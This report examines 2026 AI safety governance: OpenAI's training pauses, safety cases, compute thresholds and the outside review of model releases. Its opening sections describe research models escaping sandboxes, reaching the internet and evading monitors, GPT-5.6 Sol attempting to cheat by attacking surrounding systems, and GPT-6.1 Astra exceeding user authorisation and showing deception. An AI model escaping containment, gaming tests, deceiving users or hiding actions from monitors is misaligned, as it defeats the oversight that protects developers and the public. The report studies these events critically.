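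OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. The largest planned run was still on hold while OpenAI did smaller runs and tests to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". Alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developers intend.

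This resembles a tranche, but OpenAI did not publish which results would have allowed or stopped the large run. It did set a clear default for emergencies. If its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams get an alert and are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The new checks also use compute that could otherwise go to research. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much compute as the model activity being monitored. Experts quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) estimated that the compute used to investigate the July attack cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI said the security work had delayed its research.

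The large run restarted on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes this to new safety and security requirements for the training environment, but does not name anyone who approved the restart. It also reports favourable tests of Astra, the company's new model. In one, OpenAI gave models its hardest hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to cheat in 56 per cent of the tests, while Astra never did.

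That is a large improvement on a test that closely resembles the July incident. But the run was for future versions of Astra, and more training could change how they behave. OpenAI also designed and ran the test itself, so an outsider would want to know whether Astra behaved well because it had detected that it was being tested.

### The September pause

In September another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, reinforcement learning and internal use of those models resumed on 1 October, so the 11-day pause began around 20 September. OpenAI published its account of the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks later.

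OpenAI's evidence this time came mostly from attacking its own defences. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company moved training into offline environments and used its strongest models to try to break out of them. The models escaped from sandboxes (sealed-off environments for running code), moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws they found. According to the Tribune, the company said it had not found a way online that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding their actions from its monitors.

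Finding so many flaws suggests that the attacks were serious, but the number repaired does not reveal how many remain. A reviewer could ask for two teams to search separately and compare their lists. If one team finds 20 flaws and the other 15, with 10 on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is:

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The teams have found 25 different flaws between them, so about five are probably left. The estimate is too low if some flaws are so obscure that both teams tend to miss them, and two teams using the same AI model may well miss the same flaws. The word "trivially" in OpenAI's statement also sets a modest standard, since a route that is hard for one model may be easy for the next.

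METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI safety, reported on 22 October that they had found several weaknesses in some of OpenAI's defences during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

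| | Large run held in August | Pause in September |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Training of the most capable models |
| Restart | 28 August | 1 October |
| Published evidence | New security requirements, and tests of Astra | Attacks on the new defences, and repairs |
| Named decider | None | None |
| Outside approval | None announced | None announced |

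Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leaders would normally have decided whether to resume the run, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting that framework. OpenAI itself asked to resume, gathered the evidence and judged it. It did stop a valuable run twice, which a company interested only in speed probably would not have done, but too little has been published to show whether the restarts were sound.

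Training has continued since then under tighter controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes separate safeguards for research, internal use and release. The same month, OpenAI agreed that METR would examine its largest reinforcement-learning run, as part of a wider plan to bring outside evaluators into the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also reports that California had sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". By December 2026, OpenAI had not announced that any of its outside critics or examiners could stop a run.

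### Safety cases for training

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Operators in safety-critical industries have long had to write safety cases. On 28 September, during the second pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It said these should ideally be full safety cases, but called that standard an "aspirational north star".

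*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed something similar: that developers should be able to explain why a system was safe enough to develop or deploy, with training counted as part of development. OpenAI's proposal went further by making the documents a condition of continuing, which puts the burden of proof on the people who want the training run.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists much of what a developer would have to show. The developer should clean its training tasks so that models do not earn rewards for cheating, and use partly trained versions of the model to attack its own sandboxes. It should track how often the model realises it is being tested, and set limits beyond which the run would be blocked. It should also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did, and have live monitoring that can pause a run automatically.

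A training run is harder to justify in advance than a bridge or a reactor, because the model's abilities and tendencies emerge during the run, whereas an engineer has a design before building starts. A case written at the start can cover the sandbox, the monitoring and the rules for stopping, but the developer can only guess what the model will be like. The developer would need to revise the case as training goes on, which is probably why OpenAI wrote of "continuing" a run.

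#### Who would judge them

The reviewers in OpenAI's proposed guidelines for frontier AI training are all insiders. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, says that several senior managers, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each run's safety case, and that any one of them could veto the run. The research managers in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

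If each of three managers has an even chance of spotting a serious flaw and they judge independently, all three will miss it 12.5 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). But if they all read the same summary and it leaves the flaw out, three vetoes are little better than one. Adding vetoes also stops more sound runs. If each manager independently stops one sound run in ten by mistake, together they will stop about 27 per cent.

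A research vice-president responsible for a run would be judging a request from their own department, much as General Wheeler sat on the task force that reviewed his own troop request. Performance reviews might make such a manager more careful, but one whose other targets depend on finishing the run could still be tempted to approve a weak request. The head of safety is less involved in the request, but the chief executive can replace either of them.

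OpenAI fired three safety researchers at about the time training resumed. One of them, Jasmine Wang, had helped lead the safety-case programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, told the company's oversight bodies that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that the researchers had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right. Either way, unlike an outside reviewer, an employee who reviews a safety case depends on the company for a job.

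By November OpenAI had made safety cases part of its routine. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that can halt the output of a research job's models within 35 seconds of an order. Every research job in which models act as agents must link to an approved safety case. If Control Room fails, every job loses permission to use the models.

Six weeks after calling safety cases an aspiration, OpenAI was requiring one for each such job. The company may have worked fast, or the documents may be much simpler than the ones aviation regulators expect. A computer can check that a job has an approved safety case, but someone still has to check whether the argument in it is sound.

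### What a compute threshold can do

Regulators need some way to decide which training runs deserve attention, and many have chosen the amount of compute. For a common type of language model, a rough estimate of the calculations needed for the first stage of training is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁵ calculations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, so the presumption would apply to this one. The model would fall below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law, which also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

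Compute is a good trigger because a developer can estimate it before a run begins, and because large runs need chips and electricity that are hard to hide. The European rule requires a developer to notify the authorities within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the compute threshold. A trigger based on dangerous behaviour would come later and would give the developer a reason not to look for such behaviour.

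But the same amount of compute can produce models with very different abilities. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of eight in two years, and a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations using about 1.25 × 10²⁵. A threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would not cover the later model, even though it was just as capable. Developers can also improve abilities without adding much training compute, by training a small model on the output of a large one or letting a finished model spend longer on each answer.

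Compute is an even poorer guide to how a model will behave. In OpenAI's cheating test, Astra was the more capable of the two models and also behaved better. The incidents of July and September depended heavily on what the models could access. Connecting a training environment to the internet could make a run much more dangerous while adding almost no computation. Reviewers therefore have to examine the model, its safeguards and its environment, and can use the compute threshold only to choose which runs to review.

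OpenAI has suggested a different trigger. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December, says that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president, want companies to prove that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If *p*₁ to *pₙ* are the probabilities that the model gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next, then:

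perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₙ*)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gave each correct token a probability of one-eighth would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is a closer measure of ability than compute is, because it would reflect more efficient training.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that the figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Developers also divide text into tokens differently, which makes comparison harder. OpenAI published figures for its own models, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

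The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play. OpenAI said it had paused training without knowing whether its rivals had comparable standards, and that shared standards would keep careful companies from falling behind. Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for new advanced models by six weeks, for reasons unrelated to any safety incident. If each company measures its own models, it will also control when a review begins.

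## Who reviews decisions to release AI models?

A committee of the nonprofit board that controls OpenAI can stop the company from releasing a finished model. Nearly all of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the business. Most other reviewers of new models can only criticise them or alert a regulator, and OpenAI has not given any outsider the power to stop a training run.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

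In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to turn its business arm into a public benefit corporation, which can sell shares but must also pursue a stated public purpose. In return they obtained 20 commitments, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the change. On questions of safety or security, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. They may not weigh shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit board's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can halt a release.

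The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said it had also delayed models many other times by asking for more information before a final review. So in practice the company has to satisfy the committee before a release. Kolter added that nobody had pushed back. That could mean that OpenAI takes the committee seriously or that the committee has never asked for anything very costly. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right without knowing which models the committee delayed, for how long and why.

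Kolter is the only nonprofit director who is not also on the company's board. OpenAI promised to add a second within a year of the restructuring, but had not named one by September 2026. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who recently joined both boards, run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers. Committee members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the business. If they have no staff, they depend on OpenAI's employees for evidence about OpenAI, much as Johnson depended on Westmoreland's command.

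The committee's record before the Hugging Face attack is also unclear. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack, but it has not said whether it had told the committee about earlier escapes from test environments.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its testing. The suit also names the company's nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, as a defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta's office had helped negotiate the committee's powers a year earlier. His office calls the July attack "entirely foreseeable" in Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims, but the state is asking for injunctions, so a judge could eventually impose limits that the committee did not.

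### The model that OpenAI held back

On 28 September OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for how it reported its work to them. Jain also described a trade-off, since a model that stays strictly within its instructions may give up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to this than earlier models. But it was more prone to deception, according to Jackson (2026) in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*.

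OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that the company's Safety Advisory Group may review such decisions and that its Safety and Security Committee oversees them. It does not say that either group made this decision.

Jackson gives OpenAI a fair amount of credit but argues that a private company should not decide whether to release a potentially dangerous product to the public. A company's refusal to release its own model is fairly easy to trust because the company gives up revenue, but its claim that a model narrowly met the standard for release is harder to trust. Outsiders would have less reason to believe OpenAI if it had released GPT-6.1 Astra based on the same tests.

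### Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the company's rules for increasingly dangerous models. Since February 2026 it has required Anthropic to publish risk reports, which explain how dangerous its models are and why it thinks the risk is acceptable. In some circumstances, outsiders must also review the reports. Anthropic chooses these reviewers, and their disagreement does not block a release.

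In March the nonprofit METR reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of people using it. METR (2026) had an unredacted copy dated 11 February and received a revised version on 3 March, so Anthropic changed the report during the review. Customers were already using the model by then, so the review could improve the argument for having released it but came too late to inform that decision.

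METR was much more critical in May of a section of another Anthropic report, about the risk that AI will automate AI research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and pointed out that its own earlier research had found answers to similar surveys unreliable. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

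This showed only that Anthropic had not proved the risk was low, not that the risk was high. Under the rule that Bundy reported to Johnson in 1968, someone who requests troops and fails to justify the request does not get them. When Anthropic fails to persuade METR, the public gets a critical review. The review is still useful because Anthropic's customers and rivals can read it, but the burden of proof has little force because the model stays on sale anyway.

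METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them. A company could withdraw both from a reviewer it disliked.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring independent evaluators into the company, with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman quickly said OpenAI would do the same. Both companies then sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they worried about trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

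#### Anthropic

Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. It can remove information in a few predefined categories, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was cut. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. Unlike METR, which is there at Anthropic's invitation, bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers over the bank.

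METR has the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish, while those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at the lowest level, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, whose AI subsidiary Faculty leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own conditions for an outside evaluator include economic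 independence, and it is hard to see how Accenture meets that condition.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research has a team of six at the company for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers.
- METR is looking for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
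- Transluce has about six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

OpenAI's terms are narrower than Anthropic's. According to Apollo's announcement, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

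OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, as Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) Suppose 5 of the 100 people who worked on a model know about a serious problem. An assessor who interviews 10 of the 100 at random has this chance of meeting at least one of the five:

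1 − (95/100 × 94/99 × … × 86/91) ≈ 0.42

With 30 random interviews, the chance rises to about 84 per cent. If the company picks the interviewees, the chance could be zero, and the assessor couldn't tell. OpenAI may have good security reasons for choosing the interviewees, but it could let assessors pick from a full list of the people who worked on a model, and explain any request it refuses.

Apollo is testing four claims, one of which is that models have not attempted to subvert their developers during internal use. One confirmed attempt would disprove this claim, but Apollo could go four months without finding one even if the claim were false. A report of no attempts would therefore be much more informative if it included how much of the internal use Apollo had examined and how likely its methods were to catch an attempt.

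People disagree about whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. The assessors get access to unreleased models, source code and training data when an assessment needs them, but thezvi notes that they cannot see the company's internal chat and that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assignment is narrower than the one METR proposed. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October, recalled seeing auditors negotiate for small improvements in access after Altman had publicly promised far more. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that Balesni and his colleague Tomek Korbak believe the company fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI denies that this was the reason.

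The programme also has little to do with release decisions so far. OpenAI and Transluce plan a second assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027, in which Transluce would learn how test results affect decisions to release a model.

More access would not solve every problem. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, and had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. The Redwood researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Alex Mallen, also of Redwood, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about how a model behaves outside the settings in which it was tested.

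### American review before release

In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He directed a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, to design a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*).

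By August the White House had decided to keep the details secret. Developers could not look up which abilities would bring a model under review, when the 30 days began or whether the government could extend them. De Mooy also found that nobody had defined what happens when the 30 days run out. Since the order creates no permit, a company should legally be free to release its model on day 31. The government would need another law to stop it.

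That summer, the government issued an export-control order that shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for 19 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to selected users for two weeks. About 100 organisations had approved access, but the government had not published how it chose them. After that shutdown, a company may not feel free to go ahead with a release on day 31 if the reviewers are still unhappy. De Mooy thinks the process worked through pressure, and that developers probably calculated that resisting would hurt them more than complying.

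The law therefore puts the burden of proof on the government, but in practice the company probably bears it. It would be easier to tell who bears it if the government published its decisions and the reasons for them. A secret review can protect the public, since the NSA may know about threats that it cannot safely describe. But secrecy makes it hard to tell whether officials are judging the danger of a model or doing a favour for a company they like.

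Thirty days is also short compared with the four months Apollo has for its work at OpenAI, or the six weeks Transluce has to assess one set of tests. The NSA group could test a model's hacking skills in a month, particularly if it started before training was complete, but it would be much less likely to discover whether a model hides its intentions.

Another federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was already testing models before the order. It has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, accepts that CAISI's security tests may be rigorous but objects that it calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, not an independent evaluator. CAISI had never had the power to block a release, and days after Trump signed the order, his administration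 reportedly told it to stop publishing its assessments.

### The White House Accord and Illinois's audit law

On 29 September Trump presented the White House Accord, signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord is voluntary, and each company can choose its own auditor and negotiate what the auditor sees. None of them agreed to wait for an auditor's approval before releasing a model.

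ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that its November assessments support its commitments under the accord. More than two weeks before the signing, Altman had promised to embed evaluators, so the accord may have changed little at OpenAI. It could matter more at companies that had promised nothing, such as Meta and Nvidia.

Illinois relies on auditors under a law, Senate Bill 315. Audits are usually good at checking whether a company follows its own written rules. If those rules are weak, a company can pass the audit and still release a dangerous model, so someone else has to judge whether the rules are good enough.

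### The European Union's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Commission selects up to 60 members for renewable two-year terms. Members must be independent of every company that provides AI systems or general-purpose models, and their declarations of interests are public. OpenAI's and Anthropic's evaluators do not have to meet a similar legal requirement.

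Article 90 of the Act lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that the model belongs in the Act's category of models with systemic risk. The alert must give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. If the panel needs information from a company, it can ask the Commission to demand it.

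The panel cannot stop a release. After an alert, the Commission may request documents, evaluate the model itself and ask the company to reduce the risk. It may also ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2026.

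The Act divides the burden of proof among the panel, the Commission and companies. The panel needs only a reasoned suspicion to send an alert, but the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern" from its own evaluation before it can ask for measures against a systemic risk. If a company's model crosses the Act's compute threshold, the company must present arguments to persuade the Commission that the model does not pose systemic risk.

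Companies don't need the Commission's permission to release a model, so customers may use one for months before the experts know enough to send an alert. Reviewing models after release suits risks that emerge gradually, and it avoids delaying most releases. It works badly if a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), because people who have copied them can keep using the model after a recall.

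### How the arrangements compare

Illinois's auditors are not in the table, which covers the other arrangements in force in December 2026.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the reviewers | What they can see | Can they block a release? | Who has to make the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | Information it requests from the company | Yes | In practice, the company |
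| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Nearly what its risk staff see | No | Anthropic, in its risk reports |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | Selected models, data and staff | No | OpenAI makes claims, which the assessors test |
| Review under the executive order | The US government | New models, for up to 30 days | No, but the government has used export controls | In law, the government |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | Each company | What each company agrees to | No | Left to each company |
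| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | Information the Commission can demand | No, but the Commission can act on an alert | The panel for an alert, then the Commission |

None of these is a temporary outside panel like the one that advised Johnson. OpenAI's committee is a standing part of its board. The EU's scientific panel, despite its name, is also a standing body. It advises a regulator and can raise an alarm about any general-purpose model at any time. The NSA's group resembles a regulator without the power to license. METR's work at Anthropic is closest to an auditor's.

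Apollo and Transluce are closer to an independent expert panel, because they work at OpenAI for a fixed period on a fixed question. But they are studying how OpenAI trains, tests and internally uses its models, and nobody has asked them whether it should release a particular model.

### The panel that would have verified AGI

A contract between Microsoft and OpenAI once provided for an outside panel, though not to decide whether a model was safe to release. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI" technologies. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording from then on. For years, the companies' agreement was that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

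This made a great deal of money depend on a vague term. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves room to argue about "most", "outperform" and what counts as work. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that an unpublished 2023 agreement used a different test, under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This was easier to measure, but a company could in principle earn $100 billion from a very popular product that was far below human ability.

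Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Nolan (2025) writes in *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains* that Microsoft reportedly feared OpenAI would use an impressive model as an excuse to declare AGI too early. On 28 October 2025, as part of OpenAI's restructuring, the two companies announced that "an independent expert panel" would verify any declaration.

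Several terms depended on AGI, according to OpenAI (2025):

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, though it would make the payments over a longer period.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its position as the only cloud company to sell access to OpenAI's models through an API (a connection for other software), would last until AGI.

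Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would run through 2032 whatever the panel decided, and would include models developed after AGI. So the panel could not end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's products, as an early declaration of AGI might once have done.

The announcement did not name the panel's members or say who would choose them. It also gave no criteria for AGI, standard of proof or deadline. A joint statement on 27 February 2026 said only that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had reached it were unchanged.

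The default favoured Microsoft on revenue, because OpenAI would keep paying until the panel agreed. OpenAI therefore had the burden of persuading the panel, however strict the standard was. If OpenAI earned $50 billion a year and owed Microsoft 20 per cent of it, each year the panel took to agree would cost OpenAI $10 billion. With that much at stake, both companies would have fought over the choice of every panel member, and the loser would have had good reason to challenge the verdict in court.

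The panel would have had more power than the Wise Men because its verdict would have changed the contract without anyone else's approval, which made it closer to an arbitrator than an adviser. But its subject was narrower, since the members could have verified AGI without considering whether it was safe. OpenAI could also have released a dangerous model without consulting the panel, as long as it did not call the model AGI.

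OpenAI and Microsoft published new terms on 27 April 2026. Microsoft's licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from that phrase that the AGI clause was no longer in force, and The Verge, a technology news site, agreed.

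Willison gives no reason for the change, but the fixed end date and cap suggest that both companies wanted to be able to estimate what OpenAI would owe without having to agree on what AGI was or who should recognise it. OpenAI was also reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would have found it hard to value a company whose payments depended on the opinion of an unnamed panel. OpenAI had not declared AGI before the terms changed, so the panel never had a declaration to verify.

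## How could an outside panel review an AI company's request?

Since 2025, researchers, campaigners, politicians and AI companies have published plans for outside review of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The plans discussed here mostly borrow from financial auditing, bank supervision and the licensing of dangerous products. None centres on a temporary panel that would judge a single request, and none bases its argument on the 1968 review of the troop request.

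The nearest thing to an outside panel is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The Commerce Department would license private verifiers to assess the largest developers, and panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks would advise it on granting and revoking the licences. These panels would assess the verifiers but never see a company's request to train a model.

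### Who would review, pay and block

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors check companies' safety claims against information the public cannot see. It describes four levels of assurance, which differ mainly in how much the auditors have to trust what the company tells them.

| Level | Length | What auditors see | Rough cost | What they could still miss |
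|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | The model, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Undisclosed training runs and any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Several months | Safety records, samples of training logs, and staff in interviews | $1 million or more | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | Anything they ask for, including major decisions as the company makes them | Several million dollars a year | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
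| 4 | Continuous | The same, with unannounced inspections and tests of the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

The paper recommends level 1 as the minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, and it describes the top two levels as not yet feasible as of January 2026. A training run could trigger a review, but the auditors would only report what they found. The paper warns that auditors who compete for contracts from the companies they judge may end up approving them without real scrutiny. It lists other sources of money, such as insurers or an industry levy, but does not choose one because there is little evidence about which works.

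*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, argues that AI models should have to pass a check before release. CAISI (the federal testing centre) or licensed private verifiers could do the checking. Sexton objects to how the government shut down Anthropic's models in June, which he calls ad hoc governance. The government acted after another company found a way around one model's safeguards and told officials who had taken no part in the earlier evaluations. The same criticism would apply to a panel convened for a single request if nobody had written its rules beforehand.

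Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, published its own blueprint, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, in August. Government examiners would work alone at first, and private verifiers might join them once enough good ones existed. Companies would pay the verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one company. Senior officials could halt training or a release in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it.

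In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes making review optional. A government commission would license several private bodies to certify AI companies, and certified companies would be protected from lawsuits over what users did with their models. If a body's licence were revoked, every company it had certified would lose that protection, a rule meant to discourage companies from all choosing the most lenient body.

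OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals in June 2026. Under OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, CAISI would eventually have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and the company would publish the findings and its response. If CAISI ran out of time, the company could go ahead without penalty, so a government could end the reviews by underfunding CAISI. Sexton puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and wants at least $100 million. The Institute for Security and Technology's critique, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, points out that OpenAI's plan relies on evaluation methods and certified assessors that do not yet exist.

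Anthropic (2026) proposes that at least one independent evaluator read a company's unredacted risk report, question the company and publish a review. It suggests pooled funding, and random assignment of highly rated evaluators so that companies cannot pick a lenient one. It also describes, without committing to any, ways a government agency could stop a company from releasing more models, for example if the evaluator had too little time or access.

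| Proposal | Who reviews | Who pays | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues | Private auditors | Undecided, but not the company at level 3 | Nobody |
| Sexton | CAISI or licensed verifiers | The government, or companies if verifiers do it | Whoever runs the mandatory check |
| ARI | Government examiners, perhaps joined by verifiers | The government, and companies through a fund | Officials for 72 hours, then a court |
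| Dean Ball | Licensed private bodies | Not stated, but probably companies | Nobody, though a company can lose its legal protection |
| OpenAI | CAISI, and auditors the company hires | The government for CAISI, companies for auditors | Nobody |
| Anthropic | An independent evaluator | Pooled or public money, if available | Possibly an agency or a court |

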